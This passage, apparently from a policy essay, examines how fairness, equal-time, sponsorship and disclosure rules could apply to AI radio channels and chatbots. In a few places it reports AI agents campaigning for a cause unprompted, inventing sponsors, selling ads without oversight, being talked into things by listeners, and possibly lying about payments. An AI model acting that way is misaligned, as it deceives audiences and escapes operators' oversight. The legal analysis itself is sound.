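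Complying would also cost less than it did for a small station in 1964. An hour of free replies then meant an hour without income, but an operator can now add a segment, or even a second stream, for almost nothing. This removes part of the financial pressure that Hazlett and Sosa describe, but not the risk of legal costs. The easiest way to avoid that risk is still to avoid politics, which an AI presenter can be told to do in one line of instructions. Zhang notes that OpenAI has tried to limit bias by stopping its chatbot from answering questions likely to produce a biased response, and calls this a stopgap. A balance duty could lead many AI stations to do the same and end up sounding like the GPT station.

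Balance can also mislead. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found in 2004 that about half of the climate articles they sampled from four leading American newspapers gave roughly equal attention to human and natural explanations for global warming, long after most scientists had accepted the human cause. An AI presenter told always to give both sides could repeat this mistake on every scientific question, or invent an opponent where none existed. The word "due" in the British rule helps because it lets a broadcaster give a weak view little time. But on an unsupervised channel, the model would have to decide which views are weak.

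If the regulator decides instead, it needs an official view of what is neutral. The American record on this is poor. In 1928 the FCC's predecessor renewed the licence of WEVD, a Socialist station in New York, but warned it to show due regard for other people's opinions. The following year it refused to let a Chicago trade union station expand because it thought stations should serve the general public and not one class. It did not see commercial stations that reflected the views of business as partisan in the same way. Trump's order also treats one political outlook as neutral, though a different one.

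AI would make an official definition of balance more powerful because channels would apply it more uniformly. Thousands of licensees each applied the fairness doctrine in their own way, so their mistakes differed. Operators of AI channels would probably comply by relying on the neutrality settings of a few model suppliers. Every station might then present the same two sides of each question in the same proportions and leave out the same third view, so listeners would hear less variety across stations, although each station would be more balanced.

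Defenders of partisan stations reply that balance across the whole market is enough. The FCC took this position in 1985, and the Russian state channel RT used it against Ofcom, arguing that its British viewers already knew the dominant account from other media and watched RT for the Russian one. According to the law firm Wiggin, Ofcom refused to consider the dominant account because a broadcaster must give due weight to a wide range of views and cannot do so by implication alone. Ofcom's reasoning makes sense for a channel that may be the only one people watch, but less sense for an AI station with thirty listeners among thousands of stations, provided those stations really differ.

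A full fairness doctrine would therefore be a poor fit for most AI channels, even in countries whose constitutions allow one. A narrower duty would deal with the Claude station without regulating its politics. When logs or complaints show that a channel has been campaigning, the operator would have a few days to choose between continuing the campaign while telling listeners which side the station supports, and correcting the station. For channels with national audiences, European regulators could add a British-style duty, judging compliance over a month of output and acting only against clear and lasting imbalance.

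## Can equal time for candidates be applied to AI channels?

The equal-time rule is the only rule on political balance that American broadcasting still has, and it covers only candidates. Congress wrote it into section 315 of the Communications Act, so the FCC could not repeal it along with the fairness doctrine. It is also easier to check, because the FCC only has to decide whether a candidate appeared and whether the opponents got a comparable chance, not whether a station's output was fair. But the rule would not cover an AI channel that campaigns without putting a candidate on air, or a chatbot that influences voters without using airtime.

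### How section 315 works

The rule protects legally qualified candidates. According to FCC guidance from January 2026, they must have publicly announced that they are running and be eligible to hold the office. FCC rules also require a place on the ballot or a serious write-in campaign. A station can therefore interview a senator as often as it likes until the senator announces, even if everyone expects the senator to run.

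A candidate "uses" a station by appearing in a positive way, with a voice or picture the audience can identify, even if the appearance isn't political. When Arnold Schwarzenegger ran for governor of California in 2003, against more than 130 other candidates, television stations kept his films off the air to avoid owing his opponents equal time. In the 1980s William Branch, a television reporter in Sacramento, wanted to run for a town council and found that his ordinary news reports would count as uses. His station calculated that it would owe his opponents about 33 hours of airtime, and in 1987 a federal appeals court refused to exempt him.

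The station doesn't have to invite the opponents, but it must record a free appearance in its online political file as soon as possible. An opponent then has seven days from the appearance to ask for time. If one does, the station must offer a similar amount of time, on the same financial terms, when the audience is likely to be comparable. Brendan Carr, then an FCC commissioner, accused NBC of evading the rule when Kamala Harris appeared on *Saturday Night Live* just before the 2024 election. But Terry and Ugland (2026) note in *Unequal Enforcement Of The Equal Time Rule* that NBC broke no rule, because it offered Donald Trump equal time.

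The exemptions for news date from 1959. Lar Daly, a perennial candidate running for mayor of Chicago, demanded equal time because local newscasts had shown the incumbent, Richard J. Daley. The FCC agreed. Within months Congress exempted four kinds of "bona fide" news programming: newscasts, news interviews, on-the-spot coverage of news events, and news documentaries in which the candidate's appearance is incidental. Since 1975 the FCC has treated many debates as news events, so a station can broadcast a debate between two leading candidates without giving equal time to everyone else on the ballot.

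### Why stations may not edit candidates

Section 315 forbids a station from censoring a candidate who is using its airtime. In 1972 the FCC ruled that stations in Georgia could not reject openly racist advertisements by J. B. Stoner, a segregationist running for the Senate.

The ban raised a problem with defamation, which the Supreme Court resolved in *Farmers Educational & Cooperative Union v. WDAY* (1959). A. C. Townley, an independent candidate for the Senate in North Dakota, demanded time on the station WDAY to answer his opponents and used it to accuse them of conspiring with the Farmers Union to set up a Communist "Soviet" in the state. The union sued Townley and the station.

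The Court held that WDAY could not have cut the accusation. A station that could remove defamatory remarks would have to judge them in a hurry, and would probably remove anything doubtful or use the power to silence candidates it disliked. Townley had no immunity from the union's claim, but the Court held, by five votes to four, that the station did, because it would be unfair to make a broadcaster pay for words the law had forced it to carry.

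The ban on censorship might be harder for an AI channel to obey than the duty to offer time. AI companies train their models to avoid hateful content, and operators often add filters. An AI presenter that muted a candidate like Stoner, or replaced his words with a polite summary, would be working as its makers intended but breaking the law. The operator would have to send the candidate's voice straight to the stream so that the model could not interrupt it. *WDAY* would then protect the operator from a lawsuit over the candidate's words, but not over the AI presenter's replies, because the operator was free to control those.

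### The dispute over *The View*

For many years the FCC interpreted the news interview exemption generously, extending it to Phil Donahue's talk show in 1984, Howard Stern's in 2003 and Jay Leno's in 2006, according to Freedom Forum's *What Is the Equal Opportunities Rule?* On 21 January 2026 the FCC's Media Bureau told television stations that other talk shows could not rely on those decisions. A programme qualifies if it is regularly scheduled, the broadcaster or an independent producer controls it, and its makers choose its guests, content and format for newsworthiness and not for partisan purposes. The bureau said it had seen no evidence that any current late-night or daytime talk show would qualify, and encouraged programme makers who wanted certainty to petition for a ruling.

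The FCC's main reason was that stations use a valuable public resource, the spectrum, and Congress did not want them to favour a candidate with it. It took the words "bona fide" as a sign that Congress had expected stations to stretch the exemptions. It also said that the Leno ruling covered only his programme, which has ended, and contradicted a 1960 decision about an earlier host, Jack Paar. Republicans had also complained that late-night shows were abusing the exemption. The Washington Examiner's *FCC warns late-night and daytime talk shows about political equal-time exemptions* cites a count by the Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, in which these shows hosted 31 Democrats and no elected Republicans in the second half of 2025. The count explains the complaint, but it does not show a breach, because Section 315 concerns opposing candidates and not parties.

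Daniel Suhr, writing on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog Notice & Comment, defends the FCC's approach as consistent with its past. He says the FCC read the exemption broadly from 1984 to 2006 and used more traditional language in 2008 and 2015. But Freedom Forum points out that since 2002 the FCC had granted every request for the exemption from a similar talk show, so broadcasters had good reason to think the question was settled.

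The first target was *The View*, ABC's daytime talk show, which had interviewed James Talarico while he was seeking the Democratic nomination for a Texas Senate seat. *FCC Seeks Comment on Whether ABC's The View Qualifies* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, reports that on 11 February the Media Bureau asked KTRK, ABC's Houston station, whether it had recorded the appearance in its political file and whether the show was really a news interview programme. On 26 March the bureau asked for more information and directed the station to petition for a ruling.

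KTRK and ABC filed their petition on 7 May. They relied on a 2002 ruling that exempted *The View* and argued that the equal-time statute would not survive a First Amendment challenge today. Michigan Public's *ABC argues Trump administration is trying to chill free speech* (2026) quotes the network as saying that political debate flourishes on podcasts, cable and social media, where the rule does not apply. A text released by the advocacy group Protect Democracy (2026) makes the narrower argument that the FCC may not use even a valid rule to punish a programme's opinions.

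On 22 May the FCC asked the public whether *The View* qualified, whether its makers chose guests to help or harm particular candidates, and whether the statute itself was constitutional. It also stressed that the rule does not stop anyone from interviewing a candidate. By early July it had received more than 77,000 comments (Noveck, 2026, *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'*). ABC said most of them supported the show.

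In mid-July the website of Sean Hannity, a conservative presenter, relayed a report that the FCC was about to rule that ABC's *The View* is not a news program (*FCC Poised to Rule ABC’s “The View” Is Not a News Program*). The FCC does not appear to have issued that ruling before the November elections. On 25 November a federal judge blocked the FCC's early review of ABC's station licences, finding that the network would probably succeed in its First Amendment claim (de Guzman (2026), in *‘Not a Close Case:’ Judge Strikes Down Trump Administration’s Targeting of ABC*). Her order did not settle the equal-time question, although she found that officials' anger at *The View* was one of the motives for the review.

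Even without a ruling, the inquiry reduced candidates' access to the programme, although the equal-time rule was meant to give more of them access to television. Tani (2026), in *'The View' throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry*, reported for Semafor in July that the show had booked fewer candidates since February. ABC's lawyers later told the court that the show had stopped hosting candidates in the months before the elections, according to NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026). They also said that Jimmy Kimmel's interview with Talarico had gone on YouTube rather than his ABC programme because of the pressure. ABC had an interest in showing harm, but Semafor had reported the drop in bookings before ABC sued.

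The FCC has treated talk radio more gently than late-night television, and Terry and Ugland criticise it for this unequal enforcement. The January notice addressed only television, although Wiley Rein observed in *FCC Equal Opportunities Rule May Apply to Talk Shows* (2026) that its reasoning would appear to cover radio too. ABC said in its petition, as quoted by TV Technology, that the FCC had shown no inclination to apply its new reading to radio. The statute covers every broadcasting station, so it provides no basis for the difference. Part of the difference in outcome is lawful, though, because a radio host who praises a candidate for three hours without inviting the candidate on has not triggered the rule.

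### An AI host interviewing a candidate

If Congress extended section 315 to internet streams, an AI presenter's interview with a candidate would count as a use, because the candidate speaks and the audience recognises the voice. Under the law, it doesn't matter who asks the questions.

It is harder to determine whether the interview would qualify as bona fide news. Software can easily keep a regular schedule, but its control over the programme is less certain. The exemption assumes that a broadcaster or producer decides who appears, and outsiders can manipulate an AI presenter, as listeners did on Andon FM. If a campaign volunteer could talk an agent into giving a candidate an hour, the campaign would in effect have controlled the programme.

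Newsworthiness is the hardest condition to test, because it depends on why somebody chose the guest. The FCC can ask a human producer for emails and notes, but an AI agent's reasoning text is less reliable evidence. The pattern of invitations would be a better test. The agent's reasons would hardly matter if it invited every candidate in a race on the same terms. But the operator should lose the exemption if the agent repeatedly invited only one, even if nobody intended to help that candidate.

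Offering equal time would take an AI station little effort. It could interview all of Schwarzenegger's opponents in a week, at any hour that suited them, and the same presenter could ask each the same opening questions. The practical difficulty is recognizing when equal time is owed. Andon's agents could take calls from listeners, and a caller might be a candidate. An operator would need to check guests' names against official candidate lists and alert a person to any match, because the opponents have only a week to respond.

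### A candidate's authorised double

In December 2023 the party of Imran Khan, Pakistan's imprisoned former prime minister, played a speech in a clone of his voice at an online rally. The speech was based on notes he had passed to his lawyers. If an American candidate authorised a clone like this to speak on a channel covered by section 315, it would probably count as a "use". The FCC already counts photographs and old films, so the candidate doesn't need to be present. If clones didn't count, campaigns could avoid the rule by sending one to every interview.

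An unauthorised AI imitation of a candidate should not count towards that candidate's equal time. In October 2025 John Reid, the Republican candidate for lieutenant governor of Virginia, staged an online debate with an AI imitation of his opponent, Ghazala Hashmi, who had declined to debate him. If a licensed station had carried the event as an ordinary programme, Reid's appearance would have entitled Hashmi to equal time. The station could not reasonably refuse her on the grounds that the imitation had already used it.

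The FCC's present definition handles such cases badly, because it includes positive appearances that the candidate never approved. That works for old films, in which the candidate really appears. But if the definition were applied to clones, an admirer's flattering fake could give the candidate's opponents a right to airtime. A legislature should therefore count synthetic voices and pictures only if the candidate authorised them, and leave unauthorised fakes to the law on impersonation and defamation.

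It would also have to decide who is responsible for what an authorised double says. If the campaign sends a finished recording, *WDAY* applies as it would to any advertisement, so the channel may not edit the recording and is not liable for it. The same applies if the double improvises on the campaign's own system and the channel only carries the result. But if the channel's model writes the double's answers, the operator has chosen the software and its instructions. That gives it much more control than WDAY had over Townley, so immunity would be hard to justify.

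### Praise for a candidate who never appears

Suppose an AI presenter urges its listeners every few minutes to vote for a Senate candidate who has no connection with the channel and never appears on it. Even if Section 315 applied online, it would not entitle the opponents to airtime, because its duties begin only when a candidate uses the station. This is the most likely of the three cases on an unsupervised channel, because it requires only an agent that has settled on a cause, without a guest or a cloned voice, as happened on the Claude station.

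American law used to have rules for this situation, including the political editorial rule on endorsements. Under the Zapple doctrine, a 1970 policy, a station that gave or sold time to one candidate's supporters had to offer comparable time to the other side's supporters. The FCC's Media Bureau declared that the doctrine no longer applied in 2014, when it rejected complaints about Milwaukee talk-radio hosts who had backed Governor Scott Walker in a 2012 recall election.

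Reviving either rule for AI channels would be difficult in the United States. Endorsing a candidate is among the most strongly protected kinds of speech, and in *Mills v. Alabama* (1966) the Supreme Court struck down a law against newspaper endorsements on election day. An operator that wants its AI presenter to support a candidate could rely on that decision. An operator that did not know about the endorsement has a much weaker argument. A law could require it, once notified, either to adopt the endorsement openly or to stop it. This would not prevent anyone from expressing an opinion they hold.

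If a campaign pays a channel, sponsorship rules and labeling requirements for political advertisements can apply even when equal time does not. The campaign might not need to pay much, judging by how the Grok station treated its one-dollar sponsor.

### Chatbots that answer voters one at a time

Equal time makes even less sense for a chatbot. The voter starts the conversation and nobody else hears it, so an opponent never learns that there is a reason to request equal time within the seven days allowed. There is also no comparable audience to offer the opponent. A chatbot that favours one party in millions of separate answers could still affect an election as much as a popular station could.

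The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested chatbots' voting advice shortly before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025. It compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's chatbot with two established online voting guides, StemWijzer and Kieskompas. These guides ask voters whether they agree with a list of policy statements and compare their answers with the parties' recorded positions. The authority created fictional voters whose answers closely matched a particular party's positions, then gave the chatbots those answers and asked which parties suited each voter best.

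In 56% of cases the chatbots put one of two parties first, Geert Wilders's far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. One chatbot did so in more than 80% of cases. Left-leaning profiles tended to be matched with GroenLinks-PvdA and right-leaning ones with the PVV. The chatbots almost never put some other parties first, including the Christian Democrats (CDA), even when the profile had been built to match one of those parties. The authority warned voters not to use chatbots for voting advice and asked the companies to stop their systems from giving it.

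The two favoured parties won 46 of the 150 seats, or 31%, and the CDA won 18, so popularity cannot explain the result. A more likely cause is that the training data contained far more about the two best-known opponents, so a general left or right leaning was enough for the models to name one of them. That would be a failure of accuracy, which could happen without anyone intending it. The test does not show that anyone changed their vote, real users ask looser questions than the fictional users did, and the companies have since replaced those models. But the election experiments by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues showed that AI can change voters' preferences when it is used for that purpose, and bad advice could plausibly change them too.

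### What an equal-treatment duty could measure

A test based on the Dutch design could replace airtime as the measure of equal treatment. A regulator could build the same number of voter profiles for each party and record how often the chatbot put the matching party first. Suppose there are ten parties with 100 profiles each. An accurate guide would put each party first about 100 times. A chatbot with the Dutch result might put two parties first 280 times each and the other eight an average of 55 times. The regulator would compare the match rates across parties, without having to judge which party deserved more support.

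Some parties have such similar programmes that even a well-made voting guide mixes them up. The regulator should therefore run the same profiles through a conventional voting guide and count only the errors the chatbot makes beyond the guide's. It should also repeat every question many times, since a chatbot can give different answers to the same question.

AI systems can treat candidates unequally in ways other than giving voting advice. In September 2024, Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, gave users reasons to vote for Kamala Harris but declined to do the same for Donald Trump. Amazon called this an error and fixed it. A test that swaps the candidates' names, like the paired requests AI companies use to check for even-handedness, would reveal such a difference in minutes.

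False statements about candidates should be counted separately, because a chatbot can be polite to both sides and still misinform voters about one of them. After President Biden withdrew from the 2024 race, Grok wrongly told users that the ballot deadline had passed in nine states, which implied that a new Democratic candidate could not appear on the ballot there. The chief election officials of five states complained to Elon Musk in a letter, and X then began directing users with election questions to an official voting site.

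A regulator that required strict equality would also have to decide which parties count. Section 315 treats every qualified candidate alike, which is why broadcasters wanted exemptions from it. The Dutch ballot in 2025 had 27 parties, and some had published very little for a model to learn from. Under German party law, public bodies may instead vary the benefits they give according to each party's importance, subject to a minimum for parties represented in parliament. A regulator could require chatbots to give accurate facts about every party on the ballot but limit the matching test to parties with a full published programme.

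European governments could impose such a duty more easily than American ones. The EU's AI Act already classifies as high-risk any system intended to influence how people vote, though a general-purpose chatbot is not normally intended for that. In the United States, the Supreme Court's language in *Moody* makes it doubtful that the government could order a company to balance its chatbot's answers. A public body or a university could still run the tests and publish the results before an election, when companies have a strong reason to fix a chatbot that scores badly.

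Correction is harder than it was in broadcasting, where an opponent's reply reached roughly the same audience as the original appearance. A chatbot company can fix its system for future users, but those it has already misled may never ask again. It could search its records for people who had asked for voting advice and send them a correction. But in Europe those records may reveal political opinions, which data protection law treats as especially sensitive. It is safer to test each new model before the vote and send voters to a conventional guide if it fails.

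## Must audiences be told that the voice is a machine, and who pays for it?

The fairness doctrine and the equal-time rule affect what a station broadcasts. A disclosure rule only requires the station to tell the audience a fact about the programme, such as who paid for it or whether the presenter is a person. American radio stations have had to name their sponsors since 1927, but most rules on disclosing AI took effect in 2026.

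### Naming the sponsor

Section 317 of the Communications Act requires stations to name their sponsors on air, whether the sponsors pay directly or indirectly, in money, services or anything else of value. In an ordinary commercial, naming the product or its maker is enough if listeners can plainly tell it is an advertisement. A station doesn't have to disclose that it received a free record for airplay, but it must disclose a payment for playing it.

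The licensee also has to ask whether anyone was paid to put material on air. Congress added this duty in 1960, after investigators found record companies secretly paying disc jockeys to play their songs, a practice known as payola. A licensee must use reasonable diligence to learn of such payments by asking its employees and anyone else it deals with directly over a programme. A companion provision makes employees, producers and programme suppliers report the payments they know about. In 2021 the FCC went further and told stations that leased out airtime to search federal records for signs that a customer represented a foreign government. A federal appeals court struck down that requirement the following year, because the statute obliges a station to ask for information but not to investigate the answers.

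The sponsorship rule, like the equal-time rule, outlasted the fairness doctrine partly because it is in the statute and is fairly easy to check. Courts also accept disclosure requirements more readily than limits on speech. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate election spending but upheld, 8–1, the requirement that advertisements disclose who paid for them.

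If an AI agent on a licensed station sold an advertisement, as the Gemini station on Andon FM did, the licensee would have to make the announcement even if nobody there knew of the sale, because the station had received the money. The duty to ask questions fits an agent less well, since an agent is not an employee and may invent an answer when asked whether anyone paid it. A licensee would learn more by comparing the agent's accounts and messages with what it said on air. It would also have to look for payments in kind, such as free songs given in return for a recommendation.

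Section 317 does not apply when an AI agent invents sponsors, as the Grok station did, because nobody has paid. Consumer protection law might treat the claim of sponsorship as deceptive, and the company named could sue for false endorsement, but both remedies come after the broadcast. A rule for AI channels could prevent the problem by requiring a recorded payment for every sponsor named on air, which software can check before the segment goes out.

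A harder case would arise if a company paid a model supplier to make its model describe a product favourably. Every station using the model might then carry hidden advertising without being paid for it. The 1960 provision on programme suppliers covers material intended for broadcasting, and a general-purpose model is not made for broadcasting. To close this gap, a legislature would have to require model suppliers to disclose any such payment to their customers.

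### Six months of "Thy" in Sydney

The best-known undisclosed AI presenter appeared on CADA, a Sydney station owned by the Australian Radio Network (ARN). Lee (2025) reported in *'Tokenistic and backwards'* that a host called Thy presented four hours of hip-hop every weekday for about six months, and that the station never mentioned she was artificial. The show reached at least 72,000 people in its last month of ratings.

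Stephanie Coombes, a journalist who writes the newsletter The Carpet, exposed Thy as AI-generated after a tip-off. She wrote in The Carpet's *Meet Thy* that she could find mentions of Thy only on the CADA and ARN websites. Somebody then compared recordings and found that Thy pronounced phrases such as "old school" identically in different shows, according to ARY News' *Australian Radio Network Faces Backlash Over AI-generated host* (2025). The Australian Financial Review eventually got confirmation of the story. Coombes wrote in The Carpet's *Radio's Most Cynical AI Experiment Just Got Exposed* that ARN had reportedly done a good job of obscuring the truth when other outlets asked.

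Thy was a real person who worked in ARN's finance department. The trade site radioinfo reported that the name and photograph were hers and that the company had cloned her voice with software from ElevenLabs. AI also generated what the voice said. The station could therefore have truthfully said that Thy was real, which is a good reason for a disclosure rule to require stations to say who or what is speaking, not whether the presenter is real.

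No Australian rule required ARN to disclose its use of a synthetic voice. That changed on 1 July 2026, when a new industry code took effect. The regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), had registered the code in February. ACMA's *AI disclosure required under new commercial radio rules* (2026) explains that a commercial station must tell its audience when a synthetic voice hosts a regularly scheduled programme or a news broadcast. Samantha Yorke, ACMA's chief AI officer, said in an interview published by ACMA that the regulator was not forbidding synthetic hosts but wanted stations to be open about them.

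The code would have covered Thy. As ACMA describes it, the duty depends on the voice, so it would not apply to a human presenter reading an unchecked AI-written script. AAP's *Artificial announcers to be outed in radio rule refresh* reported that a group representing voice actors said the rules did not go far enough.

An Australian station may also face weaker enforcement for hiding that its presenter is a machine than for hiding who pays the presenter. The station 2UE paid a civil penalty of $360,000 because its presenter John Laws had not disclosed his commercial agreements (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2026). Laws's programme had breached a standard that the regulator wrote. The AI rule is in a code that the industry wrote, and a station that breaches a code may at first face only extra conditions on its licence.

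### Off Radio Kraków's week with AI presenters

Off Radio Kraków, a small digital channel of Polish public radio, was open about using AI but still provoked a larger protest. In October 2024 it relaunched with three invented presenters in their early twenties, and staff used AI tools to produce their words, voices and portraits. The channel had recently stopped working with about a dozen human contributors. One of them, the film critic Mateusz Demski, published an open letter against replacing people with machines, and more than 15,000 people signed his petition within days.

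One of the presenters then "interviewed" Wisława Szymborska, a Nobel Prize-winning poet who had died in 2012. The head of her foundation had given permission, but many listeners found the programme distasteful. The station's head, Marcin Pulit, denied that anyone had lost their job because of AI and said almost no one had listened to the old channel. He had planned to run the experiment for up to three months but ended it after about a week, saying it had already taught the station enough.

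Poland had no specific rule on AI presenters, and the EU's labelling duties were almost two years away. The minister for digital affairs, Krzysztof Gawkowski, responded by calling for legislation. The critics' main complaints were about jobs and the use of a dead woman's voice, so a label would not have satisfied them. But because the station had told people what it was doing, they could object in the first week, whereas CADA's listeners could not for six months.

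### The FCC's proposal on political advertisements

American regulators began with advertisements rather than presenters. In July 2024 the FCC voted three to two along party lines to propose AI labels for political advertisements on radio and television. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a station that agreed to sell time for a political advertisement would have had to ask the buyer whether the advertisement contained AI-generated content. If it did, the station would have had to announce, immediately before or during the advertisement, that the message contained "information generated in whole or in part by artificial intelligence", and record this in its online political file.

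The duty to ask was modelled on the sponsorship rule and had the same weakness, since the buyer could lie. The FCC asked for comments on what a station should do if the buyer did not answer, or if a "credible third party" later reported that the answer was false.

Brendan Carr, then a commissioner in the minority, voted against the proposal. His *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting* (2024) argued that only the Federal Election Commission could require such disclosures, and that a station could not refuse or alter a candidate's advertisement for lack of a label without breaking the ban on censorship. He also predicted that the rule would mislead voters. The FCC has no authority over streaming services or social media, so the same advertisement would carry a label on television and none online, where people might take the missing label to mean that the pictures were real. He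 expected lawyers to advise putting the label on everything because the definition of AI-generated content was so broad.

The National Association of Broadcasters (2024) agreed that the proposal missed the main problem, because nearly all deepfakes (realistic AI fakes of people or events) spread on social media, and it could identify few, if any, that had aired on broadcast stations. The association also rejected the comparison with sponsorship, because a sponsorship notice identifies who is behind an advertisement, while an AI notice describes what it is made of. In its view, using AI to smooth a crease in a candidate's suit matters no more to voters than the choice of camera lens.

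The objection about online media is convincing, but it supports a law covering every medium at least as well as it supports having no rule. The comparison with a camera lens works for an advertisement because a campaign chose the message and is responsible for it, whatever tools it used. It works much less well for an AI channel, where there may be no person who chose the words. The channel's operator also knows that it uses AI, so it doesn't have to rely on anyone else to tell it. But the proposal covered only advertisements, so it would not have applied to an AI presenter's own remarks about a candidate.

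The FCC did not finish the rule before the election and has not adopted it since Carr became chairman in January 2025.

### The presidential order of December 2025

President Trump's executive order of December 2025, meant mainly to limit state AI laws, tells the FCC's chairman to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a "Federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would override conflicting state laws. Chairman Brendan Carr told Congress that the agency would open the proceeding and was open-minded about the result, FedScoop reported. Radio Ink's *FCC Chair Praises Trump Order On National AI Standards* suggested that this could reshape the rules on synthetic voices and AI political ads on air.

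The FCC does not appear to have opened that proceeding by early December 2026. The Federal Trade Commission had already carried out another part of the same order with its draft policy statement in July, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026).

Two sets of objections to FCC action on state AI laws responded to FCC inquiries, though they are easy to mistake for responses to the order. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (California Attorney General, 2025) announced that Rob Bonta had joined 23 other attorneys general in a letter a week after the order, answering an inquiry the FCC had begun in September. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations filed comments in a related FCC inquiry into building communications networks, arguing that Congress had given the agency no power to override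 state AI laws (EPIC, 2026). Carr made a similar argument in 2024, when he wrote that Congress had confined the FCC to a few narrow duties over political advertisements. He would have to explain why the FCC could set disclosure rules for AI models if it could not require a label on a campaign commercial.

Even if the FCC adopted a standard, it might not help listeners. Under a reporting duty for models, companies would tell regulators or customers how they had built and tested their systems, but someone listening to an AI station would still not know that the voice was a machine.

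### What Article 50 requires of an AI channel

The European Union has the most complete set of rules. Article 50 of its AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Parliament and the Council adopted changes to the Act in June (Ropes & Gray, *You Talkin' to Me?*), but these postponed only one part of Article 50. Companies whose generative systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026, a deadline that has now passed, to add machine-readable marks to their output (European Commission, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*).

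The marks are a duty for the company that provides the AI system, and listeners cannot hear them. Three other duties affect what the audience learns:

- An AI system that talks with people must let them know that it is a machine, unless this is obvious. An agent must also disclose whom it is acting for.
- Whoever uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the sound or picture is artificial.
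- Whoever uses AI professionally to write text that informs the public on matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) count a simulated person as a deepfake if someone like that could plausibly exist and the audience might take the result for genuine. One of the Commission's examples is a podcast in which clones of the regular presenters' voices discuss the news. A realistic synthetic radio host would therefore normally need a label, even if its voice wasn't copied from a real person. Putting "AI" in the station's name may not remove that need, because the Commission wants operators to consider everyone likely to be listening, including children and people who know little about AI.

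A radio label has to be audible. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act — Transparency Obligations for AI-Generated Content (Article 50)* (2026), the EU's voluntary code of practice calls for a short spoken disclaimer at the beginning and reminders at regular intervals during long or live programmes. The Commission's guidelines explain that people who join late will have missed the first announcement. A slogan like Absolut Radio AI's could serve this purpose if the station played it often enough. Neither the code nor the guidelines set an interval, but once an hour, as with American station identification, would be a sensible minimum.

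The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, states that it adds no duties to those in the EU AI Act. Following the code does not guarantee compliance with the Act, but authorities will probably ask more questions of companies that have not signed it, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026).

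Article 50 reaches further than a broadcast licence because it can apply to a company outside Europe that posts a deepfake on the open internet. An American AI stream with realistic voices may therefore need a label for its European listeners. But the European Commission does not hold a broadcaster responsible for merely transmitting AI material that somebody else made, whereas the FCC would hold the licensee responsible. The labelling duties also exempt individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, which might cover a hobbyist's AI station until it earns a regular income.

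The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower, so an operator with a turnover of €100,000 would risk at most €3,000. That may not deter a company that saves a presenter's salary, although the authority could presumably fine it again if the breach continued.

### Why human editing removes the label from text

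The exemption for edited text requires a responsible person instead of a label. An unlabelled AI article can mislead because readers assume that somebody checked the facts and will answer for mistakes. If an editor has checked the facts and taken responsibility for them, that assumption is true, and a label might suggest that nobody had. The exemption also spares newspapers from labelling every article in which a journalist used AI to draft a paragraph.

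The European Commission requires review by a person with relevant knowledge, who must examine the substance and check the facts. Correcting the spelling, having an editorial policy or asking a second AI system to review the first one's output does not count. If AI changes the substance after the editor has approved it, the exemption no longer applies. The publisher should also make it easy to find out who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

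An AI channel, by definition, cannot meet this test. The guidelines therefore let operators choose between paying for an editor and labelling the text. But outsiders cannot see whether a review took place. An operator could remove the label, name an editor and have that person approve 90 items a day without reading them. A regulator would need records of who approved each item and when, like the logs that operators would keep for other purposes.

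The exemption covers only text. An editor can make an article's facts reliable by checking them, but a cloned voice is still artificial after the check. Limiting the exemption to text leads to some odd results in radio, where a script, a voice and a transcript may come from different sources.

| News bulletin | Label on the broadcast? | Label on the published transcript? |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic AI voice, AI script that an editor checked | Yes | No |
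| Realistic AI voice, AI script that nobody checked | Yes | Yes |
| Human newsreader, AI script that nobody checked | Probably not | Yes |
| Plainly robotic voice, AI script that nobody checked | Probably not | Yes |

The last two broadcasts probably need no label because the guidelines treat text as something people read, and neither voice falsely passes for a human one. Yet their listeners need a warning about the facts more than people who hear a checked script in a synthetic voice. A rule written for broadcasting should require stations to disclose synthetic voices and, separately, news scripts that no person has reviewed.

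### Social bots in Germany and AI advertisements in California

Germany has had a narrower rule since November 2020. Its interstate media treaty requires a label on automated posts on social networks if the account looks as though a person runs it. The poster must state legibly alongside the post that a program created and sent it automatically. The rule applies whether or not the program uses AI, and even if a person wrote the messages in advance. Social networks must also ensure that such posts carry the label.

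This would cover an AI presenter that had its own account with a human name and face, but probably not an account in a station's name. Neither the law nor its label depends on the operator's intent, which is an advantage with agents. California's older bot law, in force since 2019, applies only when someone uses a bot intending to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. An operator whose agent adopted a human identity by itself could deny any such intent.

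California's newer rules affect broadcasters mostly through their suppliers and advertisers. The AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Hernandez (2026) reported in *Landmark AI transparency law takes effect in California* that the act's standards give users a history of how someone made a piece of content and changed it with AI. The act binds companies that produce generative systems with more than a million monthly users, according to the National Law Review, so it does not bind a radio station that uses such a system.

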